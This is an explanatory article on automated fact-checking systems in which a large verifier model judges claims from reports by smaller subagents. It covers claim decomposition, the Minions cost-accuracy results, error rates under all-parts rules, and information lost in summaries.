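# Fact-checking with a large verifier model and smaller subagents: how it fails and why errors grow over rounds

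## How a pipeline with a large verifier and small subagents works

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with documents. The usual reason for automating the work is that professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of material online. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers, reports that researchers generally see these systems as aids to human decisions rather than independent judges of truth.

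Most recent systems rely on large language models, programs that answer a written request with text. Providers charge for these models by the token (a word or piece of a word), and a large model costs much more per token than a small one. A developer who wants to check one sentence against several hundred pages can therefore save money by having small models read the pages and a large model judge the sentence.

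The larger model is the verifier, which assigns checks to smaller models called subagents. Each subagent reads sources, meaning the original documents or passages, and sends the verifier a report. The verifier then gives the final verdict based on these reports, usually without reading the sources itself.

### One round of checking

This claim about an invented company is false: "2025 revenue rose 12%, to $448 million, mainly because the Ohio plant opened in March." The main table of the 2025 annual report does give revenue of $448 million, which is 12% more than the $400 million of 2024. But a footnote restates 2025 revenue as $436 million, so the rise was 9%.

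The verifier first splits the claim into subclaims, each worded so that a subagent can check it separately. This step is called decomposition. The claim here contains at least four subclaims: 2025 revenue was $448 million, this was 12% more than in 2024, the Ohio plant opened in March, and the opening was the main cause of the rise.

The verifier then assigns the subclaims to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post about a working system with this structure, lists what an assignment needs: a goal, a format for the answer, advice on which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends. The subagents read their sources, often in parallel. One opens the annual report, another looks through company announcements for the plant, and each sends back an answer, preferably with a quotation or a page number. A subagent can also abstain if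 its passage does not settle the matter. Abstention differs from rejection, which is a finding that the subclaim is wrong, and from a failed call, in which the model returns nothing usable.

The verifier now combines the reports into one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The revenue claim is false if any of its parts is false. If the reports do not justify any verdict yet, the verifier can ask the subagents again. A round is one full exchange, from the verifier's requests through the reports to its decision.

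If a subagent reports the footnote, the verifier can recompute the growth rate and refute the claim. If none does, the verifier may pass the claim, which would be a false acceptance. Rejecting a correct claim is a false rejection. If two subagents read the table and miss the footnote, they make a shared error, which is the same mistake from a common cause. That cause could be, for example, similar training or a premise both took from the verifier. A handoff is any point where one model's output becomes another model's input. A developer can add a check there, called a gate, before the next model uses the output. For example, a gate could block any report that gives a revenue figure without its attached notes.

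Published fact-checkers share these stages but divide them differently. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) has a single model split the claim, extract evidence from web results and give the verdict. The verdict stage receives the original claim as well as the subclaims and evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) runs every stage on one model with 4 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size) and can go back for more evidence before deciding. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025), a final agent labels each subclaim supported or not supported. It uses "not supported" both when the evidence contradicts the subclaim and when there is too little evidence, so readers can't tell from the label which was the case. Using a strong verifier over weaker readers is a further design choice, and much of the evidence about it comes from neighbouring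 tasks such as answering questions on long documents.

### Where the design comes from

Checking a text one small statement at a time became common as a way to score language models. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, breaks a machine-written biography into atomic claims, statements that each carry a single fact, and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers and others presented in 2024, uses a language model to split a long answer into facts, rewrite each so that it stands on its own, and look for support in search results. Both methods score a long text, but a verifier has to return one verdict on one claim, so it must also combine its findings on the separate parts.

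The other origin is research on how to supervise AI. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that separate workers can each handle with little knowledge of the whole. Ought, a research non-profit, tested this with human participants who each worked briefly on one piece. Paul Christiano's amplification, which he set out with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018, applies a similar idea to training. A person answers a question by delegating parts of it to copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the combined answer, and the cycle repeats.

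Research on overseeing AI usually studies a weak judge checking strong workers, because the worry is about systems that know more than whoever checks them. In this pipeline, the verifier is the more capable model, but it has not read the sources. Findings about weak judges probably apply only in part, because a weak judge may fail to follow a sound argument about the footnote, while a strong verifier would follow it easily but may never receive it.

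### The Minions protocol

A concrete version of the design, with costs attached, appeared in February 2025 from a group based mainly at Stanford. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, paired a small model on the user's own machine with a large model in the cloud and set the pair questions about long documents. The large model receives the question but never the document. A round then runs as follows:

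1. The large model writes a short Python function. When the user's machine runs it, the function cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, for example to extract the year's total revenue and to abstain if the chunk does not give it. Each pair is a job.
2. The small model works through the jobs in parallel. For each it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. A filter discards the abstentions.
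3. The large model reads what is left and either answers the question or starts another round. Its next function can use the earlier answers, for instance to look more closely at a chunk where something turned up.

The code keeps the large model's share of the work small, because the large model writes only the instructions and a loop. With c chunks, k instructions and s repeated samples of each, the number of jobs is J = c × k × s. For the revenue claim, a 100-page annual report split into five-page chunks gives 20 chunks. With three instructions (find 2025 revenue, find any restatement of it, find when the Ohio plant opened) and one sample each, there are 20 × 3 × 1 = 60 jobs. The subagents would abstain on most of them, since few pages mention any of these things.

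Sending the whole conversation again in every round would be expensive. The large model therefore carries over either just its own advice or a scratchpad of what it has learned. Developers also cap the number of rounds, and at the cap the prompt changes so that the large model has to answer with whatever it has. (In these tests accuracy rose with the number of rounds allowed, and so did cost.)

Narayan and colleagues first built a cruder version, a free chat named Minion, in the singular. The small model has the entire document, while the large model has only the question. They exchange messages until the large model has enough to answer or the chat reaches its limit. There are no chunks and no filter, and the small model must answer everything the large model asks from the full document.

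They compared the two protocols on 64 numerical questions about company filings (FinanceBench), 400 questions about patient records (LongHealth) and 500 about scientific papers (QASPER). The average context ranged from about 54,000 tokens for the papers to 143,000 for the filings. To make the last two tests harder, they added ten other patients' records to the LongHealth contexts and ten other papers to the QASPER contexts. The large model was GPT-4o, and the small one in the main comparison was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

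| Set-up | Average accuracy | Cloud cost per question | FinanceBench | LongHealth | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, with the full document | 72.4% | $0.233 | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 8B alone, with the full document | 44.4% | none counted | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Free chat (Minion) | 63.0% | $0.008 | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% |
| Chunked jobs (Minions) | 70.9% | $0.042 | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% |

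The free chat kept 87% of GPT-4o's accuracy while cutting the cloud bill about thirtyfold. Minions kept 97.9% and cut it 5.7 times. Those percentages are somewhat flattering, because the small model alone already answers 44.4% of the questions. As a share of the gap between the two models working alone, the chat closes about two thirds and Minions about 95%. (The paper also states that the chat closes 87% of this gap, which its own table does not bear out.)

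Minions' average advantage over the chat comes entirely from the patient records and scientific papers. On company filings the two are equally accurate, but Minions costs over seven times as much. With 64 questions, though, a difference of a few points would mean little. On scientific papers the chat did worse than the small model by itself, 45.0% against 53.8%. With GPT-4o in charge of the conversation, the system apparently missed answers that the small model would have found alone.

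The dollar figures cover only the cloud model. They leave out the cost of running the small model, including hardware and electricity, so a developer who rents both models would save less. Using both models also takes longer. Narayan and colleagues did not measure how much longer, but they calculate that an 8-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card, working with a 405-billion-parameter model on a server, would take at most 4.75 times as long per round as the server alone.

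### Two weaknesses in small models

To find out why the chat fell short, Narayan and colleagues tested a small model on its own. GPT-4o wrote extraction questions about 512-token passages from the company filings, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered them. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% with one task per question to 39.8% with two, 19.5% with three and 14.8% with four.

Part of that fall might come from the chance of error adding up across parts. If an answer counts only when every part is right, and each part succeeds independently 70.3% of the time, accuracy should be about 49% for two parts, 35% for three and 24% for four. The measured figures are well below that, which suggests that combining the tasks makes each of them harder. An instruction to find 2025 revenue, look for restatements, work out the growth rate and judge whether the plant explains it has four parts, and the small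 model got four-part requests right about one time in seven.

Long contexts reduced accuracy less. The model scored 59.4% when it saw only the relevant passage and 46.1% when it saw 128 passages, or about 65,000 tokens. All these scores are multiples of 1/128, so the test probably had 128 questions, which would make the drop 17 questions. The effect is probably real, but this is a rough measurement of its size.

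Minions is designed to avoid both weaknesses by giving each job one instruction and a short chunk of text. Raising the number of tasks per round from one to 16 improved accuracy by up to 14 points, but going beyond 16 lowered it.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and the protocol's results depend heavily on which models it uses. Minions' score on the patient records rose from 34.0% with the best pair of models available in November 2023 to 74.0% with the best pair available in July 2024. Small models have improved again since then. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), a retrospective by Hazy Research, the laboratory behind Minions, traces the small model's original failure to the same two weaknesses, but the laboratory's later system needs much less help from the cloud. *OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that set-ups running entirely on local hardware match or beat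 cloud models on four of eight benchmarks.

Small models still handle long contexts worse than larger models do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* reports results for GPT‑5.4 mini, a small model far stronger than any in the Minions tests. The mini scores 88.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the full GPT‑5.4's 93.0%. On a retrieval test with eight similar items buried in 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the mini scores 47.7% and the full model 86.0%. At double that length, the scores are 33.6% and 79.3%. These are the developer's own measurements, with both models at their highest reasoning setting. They suggest that short chunks are still worth using when a small model does the reading.

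The newer evidence on multi-step instructions is less direct. In *Empowering Edge Agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran small local models with cloud models on 128 computer tasks and found that instruction following was one of the abilities that made the cooperation work. They also found that stronger small models did better when they kept control and called the large model for help, whereas in a verifier pipeline the large model hands out the jobs. The tasks involved operating tools and files, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to checking claims.

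The size of the subagents may matter less than the planning above them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, to test a system led by an 8-billion-parameter model. With that model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, the system scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. It got most questions wrong at every subagent size, so this is weak support for using the smallest subagent available. Subagent size made more difference with the reasoning switched off. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, likewise report that smaller models can make the lower-level decisions in a search system without much harm, but they trained the models together for the task, which a developer connecting two off-the-shelf models would not do.

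### Systems in use

Companies already sell products built this way, though more for research and programming than for checking claims. In a system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead model (Claude Opus 4) plans the research and creates subagents (Claude Sonnet 4, which is cheaper but not small). The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead model decides whether another round is needed. A separate agent then matches statements in the finished text to their sources. Anthropic reports that this system beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test, but such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

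OpenAI recommends a similar split in Codex, its programming tool, in which a larger model plans, coordinates and makes the final judgment, while GPT‑5.4 mini subagents search code, review large files and process supporting documents. OpenAI's developer guide *Subagents* advises having subagents return summaries instead of raw output, because filling the main conversation with search notes and logs makes it less reliable. This is sensible for programming, but in a fact-checker the restatement to $436 million reaches the verifier only if a small model includes one footnote in its summary.

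## Errors made when a claim is split into parts

Suppose a claim says that revenue rose mainly because a plant opened. If the verifier splits it into the revenue figure, the growth rate and the month the plant opened, the parts leave out "mainly because", so no subagent checks whether the plant caused the rise. The verifier may then pass the causal claim unchecked, even if every subagent's report is accurate.

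### How a split changes the claim

A split can also omit a fact or add one. Both happen in an example that annotators were given for *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026). The claim is that a prime minister announced a lockdown and curfew because of rising COVID-19 cases. The first subclaim is that the prime minister announced a nationwide curfew, and the second is that the curfew was a response to rising cases. The subclaims omit the lockdown and add "nationwide". A checker could confirm both without learning whether there was a lockdown. If the curfew had covered only the capital, a checker would reject the original claim even though it never mentioned the curfew's extent.

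A subclaim can also lose the context that shows what it refers to. A subagent that receives only "the plant opened in March" may look up the wrong plant or the wrong year. To prevent this, the splitting model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites the original sentence so that it stands on its own. It then lists the relations that the subclaims must keep, such as cause, time, comparison, negation and who said what, and finally writes the subclaims.

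Splitting a claim can add trivially true subclaims that lead to errors. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) gave GPT-4o the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches, and one of the subclaims it produced was "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team." A subagent still has to find evidence for this, and if the passage it reads does not mention a team, it may report the subclaim as unsupported.

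A developer can catch additions by checking whether the original claim supports each subclaim. This check would flag "nationwide", but it can't detect the missing lockdown, because the original claim supports all the remaining subclaims. To find omissions, the developer has to check whether the original claim would have to be true if every subclaim were true. The subclaims for the revenue claim fail this second check because they leave out the causal part.

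### When every part must hold

The usual rule counts a claim as supported only if every subclaim is. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, write this as a logical AND, so one failed subclaim rejects the whole claim. The rule suits the revenue claim, but it makes true claims less likely to pass.

Suppose a claim has four subclaims and the system judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. To accept a true claim, the system has to get all four right. It therefore wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of true claims. If exactly one part is false, a false acceptance requires the system to miss that part and pass the other three, which happens 0.05 × 0.95³ = 4.3% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of subclaims gives:

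| Subclaims | True claim rejected | Claim with one false part accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 3.5% |
| 23 | 69.3% | 1.6% |

The system misses the false part 5% of the time in every row. The last column falls only because, with more subclaims, the system is more likely to reject a true one by mistake and so reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

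The independence assumption affects false rejection more than false acceptance. The system would reject 5% of true claims if the four errors always occurred together and 20% if no two ever did, so 18.5% is close to the worst case. When one part is false, false acceptance can't exceed 5%, however the errors are related.

Claims with two false parts are more worrying because the errors on those parts may not be independent. If all errors were independent, the system would accept such a four-part claim only 0.05² × 0.95² = 0.23% of the time. But in the revenue example, the $448 million and the 12% are both wrong because of one footnote, and a system that misses the footnote will pass both. If the errors on these two parts always coincide, the rate is 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5%, twenty times as high.

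The calculation also assumes that the list of subclaims is complete. If only the causal part of the revenue claim is false and the verifier omits it, the three remaining subclaims are true, and subagents that are each wrong 5% of the time will pass the claim 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. If the verifier includes the causal part, subagent errors let the claim pass only 4.3% of the time.

People do not always apply the all-parts rule. Akhter and colleagues describe a tweet reporting that a Germanwings jet with 148 people aboard had crashed in southern France. There were 150 people aboard, so the annotators marked that subclaim false, but the tweet as a whole has the label "true" because the number matters less than the crash. A system that follows the strict rule would call the tweet false and be marked wrong. Some of the false rejections in tests on real claims are probably disagreements of this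 kind.

Some evidence from long texts counts against the all-parts rule. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored the statements in machine-written answers and compared ways of combining the scores. Taking the lowest score, the closest equivalent of the all-parts rule, reduced the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average compared with taking the mean. However, they measured an answer's accuracy as the average over its statements, which a mean should track better. They also note that the lowest score may be preferable where any unsupported statement is dangerous.

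### Evidence matched to each part

Even a faithful split may not help if the system has the wrong evidence for each part. Akhter and colleagues tested this on PHEME, a collection of 1,972 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. They kept the longer rumours, using length as a rough measure of complexity. GPT-3.5 split these into subclaims, which the researchers then checked by hand. The final set had 399 claims with 1,169 subclaims.

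The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event, so that the answer could not come from later reporting. Three doctoral students labelled every subclaim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences that justified each label. Their agreement on a shared set of 300 subclaims was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. The researchers left out claims labeled "unverified". They tested three kinds of input: the whole claim with all the evidence, the subclaims with all the evidence repeated after each one, and each subclaim with its own highlighted sentences. In some runs the model also received labels for the subclaims, either the students' or its own predictions. The scores below are macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. For each label, it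 combines how many of the cases the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label.

| Input to the model | No subclaim labels | Students' labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 | – | – |
| Subclaims, all evidence repeated | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 |
| Subclaims, matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 |

Splitting claims clearly helped in one arrangement, where the model had both matched evidence and the students' labels. The gain of 0.063 is an upper limit, since people had already done most of the work. With repeated evidence and the students' labels, the gain was 0.023, which was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two tests.

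Matched evidence without labels scored slightly below the whole claim, but slightly above it on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of true and false claims that the model gets right (0.622 against 0.607). So it is unclear whether the highlighted sentences helped by themselves.

An automatic system has neither the students' labels nor their highlighting. The closest setup in the table, repeated evidence with the model's own labels, scored worst. The model found only 31% of the false subclaims, and 28% of the subclaims it labelled false were actually false. Matched evidence seems to have reduced the effect of these errors, scoring 0.596 against 0.434 for repeated evidence.

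The scores with predicted labels come from a smaller test split. Its reported percentages are consistent with 78 claims, of which only 55 were true or false, so these scores can be compared only roughly with the rest of the table. The two predicted-label scores can be compared with each other, and the gap between them is several times the variation between runs.

The paper also argues that a model which abstains on doubtful subclaims does less harm than one which guesses. To support this, it compares Qwen with a graph neural network, a much smaller model trained on the links between tweets and articles. The network labelled 35% of subclaims unverified, against Qwen's 15.8%. But neither model had a clear lead. With matched evidence, the network's labels led to a score of 0.584 and Qwen's to 0.596, and with repeated evidence the scores were 0.442 and 0.434. The network's caution also meant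 that it found only 4% of the false subclaims.

Akhter and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets, without subclaim labels or matched evidence. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has six to ten sources per claim, splitting reduced macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, each with a single source, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

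Long prompts may have caused part of the loss on MMM-Fact. These claims had about two subclaims each, so repeating all the evidence after every subclaim roughly doubled the input, and the researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens. A pipeline with subagents avoids this problem because each subagent handles its own subclaim, but the subagents must find the sentences that the students highlighted by hand.

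### How finely to split

A subclaim that isn't split enough still contains several facts. If one is false, a search may return pages about the true ones, and a small model may overlook the false one. Splitting too much produces fragments that are trivial or make little sense alone, and each fragment requires another search and adds another chance of error.

Researchers first noticed the problem in scoring. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used several methods to split biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models, into subclaims. FActScore, the share of subclaims that Wikipedia supports, changed with the splitting method even though the biographies stayed the same. The number of subclaims per biography that the original text supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. Wanner and colleagues treat a higher number as better, which rewards thorough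 splitting but does not discourage needless fragments.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024), by Qisheng Hu, Quanyu Long and Wenya Wang, examines whether splitting claims improves verdicts. Magomere and colleagues cite its finding that fragments and lost context harm both the search for evidence and the final judgment, and they reproduce some of its measurements. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, FActScore's splitting method produced about 73 subclaims per answer and a balanced accuracy of 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. VeriScore, which extracts only checkable statements, produced 28 subclaims per answer and reached 52.2%. The method with fewer subclaims did slightly better, but neither did much better than guessing on these answers.

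Zheng and Lee's comparison is more direct because it uses the same checker with and without splitting. The checker was MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to compare short claims with documents, and each claim came with the evidence needed to judge it. Across five tests, its average score was 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones. Splitting lowered the score by about 4 points on claims that link two facts from Wikipedia, 10 points on those that link three, and 14 points on those that link four.

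Splitting can hurt even a checker made for simple claims. A claim that links four facts depends on the connections between them, for example that the director of one film is also the person born in a certain town, and separate subclaims can lose those connections. Under the all-parts rule, every extra subclaim also makes it harder for a true claim to pass. The results don't separate these two causes. Zheng and Lee were also proposing a rival method that checks claims whole. In their table, PACAR, a system that splits claims, did better than MiniCheck given whole claims in two of the four tests for which PACAR has scores, but it uses different models and its scores come from its own developers.

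Since 2025, researchers have tried to use the checker's behaviour to learn how finely to split a claim. Lu and colleagues measure the density of a subclaim as the base-2 logarithm of the number of simple facts in it, so a subclaim with one fact has density 0 and one with four has density 2. They found that different checkers are most confident at different densities. One 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence was most confident with two facts at a time, so splitting down to single facts made it less confident.

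Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a subclaim in two, and rewarded it when the split made the checker more confident. A checker can be confident and wrong, but in these tests the method raised both confidence, by an average of 0.07, and accuracy, by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. They built the compound claims by joining simple facts about people, which probably makes them easier to split than claims that someone wrote as a whole.

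Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the subclaims themselves. It first imitated examples from a model with 405 billion parameters. It then received rewards for the right format, for subclaims that led the checker to the correct label, and for passing a quality checklist. Their averages over six tests are:

| Splitting method | Subclaims per text | Balanced accuracy |
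|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% |

The middle of the range did best, but the lowest row is not a fair test of under-splitting. Lu and colleagues' method ran with a different checker, and it received whole answers where the other methods received one sentence at a time. On the Copilot answers it recognised 94% of the supported ones and only 8% of the unsupported ones. The newer method recognised 61% and 50%. (Magomere and colleagues also report F1 scores, but for the Copilot answers these are higher than the recognition rates would allow if they averaged over both labels. Balanced accuracy is the safer measure.)

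In the same experiments, training only on format and the checker's feedback reduced the number of subclaims on biographies from 2.0 to 1.5 and raised F1 from 67.5% to 72.7%. On general-knowledge answers, which were unlike the training data, F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. The full method reached 73.2% on the biographies, but its 67.2% on the general-knowledge answers was slightly below the untrained model.

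A trained splitter may also need retraining when the checker changes. With a different 8-billion-parameter checker, the trained splitter's balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 16 points on the four biography tests. Some of that drop may be due to the quality of the new checker.

### Audits that found few faults

People who read the subclaims often find few faults. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite. The researchers examined 120 randomly chosen passages, most about a sentence long, and the subclaims a model had made from them. They found faults in the subclaims from 11 passages (9%). In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three needed further splitting, two contained an unresolved reference, and one had uninformative subclaims. They found no omissions or invented content.

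They then corrected the eleven by hand and ran the rest of the system again. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.07 for those passages and 0.006 across all 120. Only three scores changed by more than 0.1.

Magomere and colleagues' human evaluation of 429 sentences also favoured their trained splitter. The annotators were co-authors but did not know which method had produced which subclaims. They gave FActScore's method high marks for completeness and almost none for avoiding duplication. One of its subclaims was only that 12 February 2025 is a date.

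These audits are compatible with the studies that found harm, because an auditor checks whether the subclaims match the text in meaning, while those studies measure whether the verdict is right. The calculation with four subclaims assumed a perfect split, and the system still rejected 18.5% of true claims. People had also checked the subclaims from the Twitter rumours, but repeated evidence and predicted labels still produced the lowest score in that experiment.

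The material and the models also differ. The veterinary system's splitter was Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model than GPT-3.5, and it received the preceding part of the answer so that it could resolve references. Its passages also came with their own excerpts, whereas a subagent has to search for the evidence. A rumour or a claim that links four facts gives a splitter more chances to go wrong.

The way VetScore combines results also hides small faults. It calculates the share of a passage's content that the excerpts support, with more weight on statements that could harm an animal if wrong. The passages had about four subclaims each, so an error in one low-risk subclaim barely changes the score, though it could reverse the verdict under the all-parts rule. Kartáč and colleagues did not test that rule, so the change of 0.006 is little help in estimating how often a splitting error would turn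 a supported claim into a refuted one.

Splitting did make the researchers' scores agree better with experts. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation with veterinary experts was 0.76 with splitting and 0.46 when the model gave one overall score. The comparison gave splitting an advantage, though, because the experts had rated the same subclaims and the researchers combined those ratings with the same formula. The single-score version also had to judge support and weigh the potential for harm in one step. The result is good evidence that separate subclaims help a model reproduce this score, but weaker evidence that they help it decide whether a claim is true.

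## What is lost when the verifier reads reports instead of sources

If a subagent leaves a footnote out of its report, the verifier can't recover it by reasoning, even when the subclaims are well made and the subagent had the right documents. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, describes this limit, but it proves less about real systems than it may seem to.

### The data processing inequality

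Let Y be the correct verdict on a subclaim, C the context (the sources that a subagent reads) and M the report that the subagent writes. Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has read C. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

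If the subagent makes M from C alone, then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

A report can't contain more information about the correct verdict than the sources behind it. The subagent can vary its wording at random and still be writing "from C alone", as long as nothing else connected with the truth affects the report.

Tran and Kiela (2026) show in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the best rule for reaching verdicts from sources is at least as accurate as the best rule for reaching them from reports. Given any rule that turns reports into verdicts, someone who has the sources could write the same kind of report, apply the same rule and make errors at the same rate.

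Suppose the main tables of 100 companies all show revenue up 12%, but at 50 of them a footnote restates the figure, so a claim of 12% growth is false. Before reading a company's filing, the verifier has one bit of uncertainty about the claim. The table and footnote together remove all of it, so I(Y;C) = 1. A subagent that reports only the growth in the table sends the same report for every company, so I(Y;M) = 0 and the verifier can only guess. If the subagent also reports whether a footnote restates the figure, I(Y;M) rises to 1. The subagent can thus reduce a hundred pages to one line without losing anything that matters to this claim. The inequality limits how much information about the claim a report can contain, and a good report can reach that limit.

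### What the inequality leaves open

The theorem compares the best possible uses of the sources and of the report. Language models often fall short of the best use, particularly with long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore distinguish the full context from the effective context, which is the part a model actually manages to use. The full context always has at least as much information as the report, but the effective context may have less. A verifier that would overlook a note on page 83 may do better with a single line that mentions it. (In Tran and Kiela's own experiments, at equal budgets, a single model usually did at least as well as several.)

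A subagent can also fetch material that the verifier never had. Suppose the verifier starts with information V, perhaps only the claim itself, and a subagent searches the web for the opening of the Ohio plant and returns a report M. Then I(Y;V,M) ≥ I(Y;V), because an ideal reader can ignore a useless report. A real verifier, however, may accept a wrong report and end up worse off.

The premise that M comes from C alone also fails when a subagent draws on its training. The subagent might remember the restatement from a news story, which would make its report better than its sources, or it might remember the original $448 million from a press release and never look for a note. Developers therefore can't use the inequality to work out how much a particular pair of models will lose, and must measure the loss instead.

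### A measurement with summaries

In December 2025, a Stanford group that included several of the Minions researchers tried to measure this loss in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). A small model, the compressor, summarised a document for a given question, and a second, usually larger model, the predictor, answered from the summary alone. The compressor corresponds to the subagent and the predictor to the verifier, except that the predictor answers questions instead of judging claims. The researchers instructed the compressor to include only what the question required and not to answer it directly.

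The tests used the patient records, company filings and scientific papers from the Minions experiments, as well as chat logs (WildChat) and web pages (FineWeb). The compressors came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families and mostly had 1 to 12 billion parameters. The predictors were GPT-4o, Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 72 billion.

He and colleagues wanted a score for summaries that did not depend on the predictor, so they estimated the mutual information between document and summary. For a summary z of document x, they compared how probable z is given x with its average probability across all N documents in the test:

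Î = average of log [ p(z|x) ÷ mean of p(z|x′) over all N documents x′ ]

They averaged this score over all the documents, with 20 summaries of each. A summary equally likely for every document scores log 1 = 0, and one that could only have come from its own document scores the maximum, log N, where N is the number of documents. Each question-answering test had 20 documents, so the maximum was about 4.3 bits. The smallest models sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues usually calculated the probabilities with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

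The estimate measures how closely a summary is tied to its source, I(C;M), but a verifier needs information about the correct verdict, I(Y;M). A summary that gives the wrong date for a patient's diagnosis can still get the maximum estimate if its other details fit only that patient. On the company filings, the estimate already reached its maximum with 3-billion-parameter compressors. He and colleagues saw this mainly in collections of very different documents, where a summary can be matched to its source with little detail.

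The estimate predicts performance fairly well. On the web pages, its correlation with perplexity (a measure that rises as a model assigns lower probability to the correct answer) was −0.84. But a high score is better evidence that a compressor works in general than that a particular report is accurate.

### Enlarging the reader or the judge

Accuracy on the question-answering tests depended much more on the compressor than on the predictor:

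| Change | Patient records | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor from 1–1.5 to 7–8 billion parameters | up to 3.1 times as accurate | up to 2.6 times as accurate |
| Predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters | up to 12% better | up to 1% better |

The gain was 60% for the Qwen compressors on patient records. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a 1-billion-parameter model has more room to improve than a 70-billion-parameter one. Predictors also improved when He and colleagues enlarged them from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion. The result is still good evidence that the small model's reading limited these systems when the large model was already competent.

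This seems to conflict with the GAIA experiment, but that system failed most questions regardless of the size of its subagents, so the subagents may not have been the main problem. The Stanford result is probably the better guide when the small model only has to find an answer in a document and pass it on.

He and colleagues also report that the larger compressor needs only 1.3% more computation per summary, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise as those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This estimate seems to multiply model size by the number of tokens written, which leaves out the computation needed to read the document. The patient records in these tests had 5,000 to 7,000 words, and a fact-checker may read far more than that to produce a few sentences. The larger model would then need several times as much computation as the smaller one.

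When 7- and 8-billion-parameter compressors wrote the summaries, accuracy on patient records was up to 4 points higher than when GPT-4o read the records itself. On company filings, it reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy. The question-answering tests appear to have only 20 questions each, so 4 points is less than one question's worth, even after averaging over many summaries. It is safer to conclude that a good summary lost little than that it improved on the source.

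The company test was also easier than checking the revenue claim. He et al. kept only questions whose evidence was in one place, and they cut each filing to 21,500 tokens around that evidence. A question that needed both a table and a restatement forty pages later would have been excluded. Most of the models were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering, although a few reasoning models showed the same pattern.

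### Wrong, empty and incomplete reports

He et al. found that, of the compressors' errors, 36.3% were summaries with a wrong answer, 33.3% were summaries with no answer, and 30.4% were summaries that lacked details the question required. These percentages could come from a sample as small as 102 errors.

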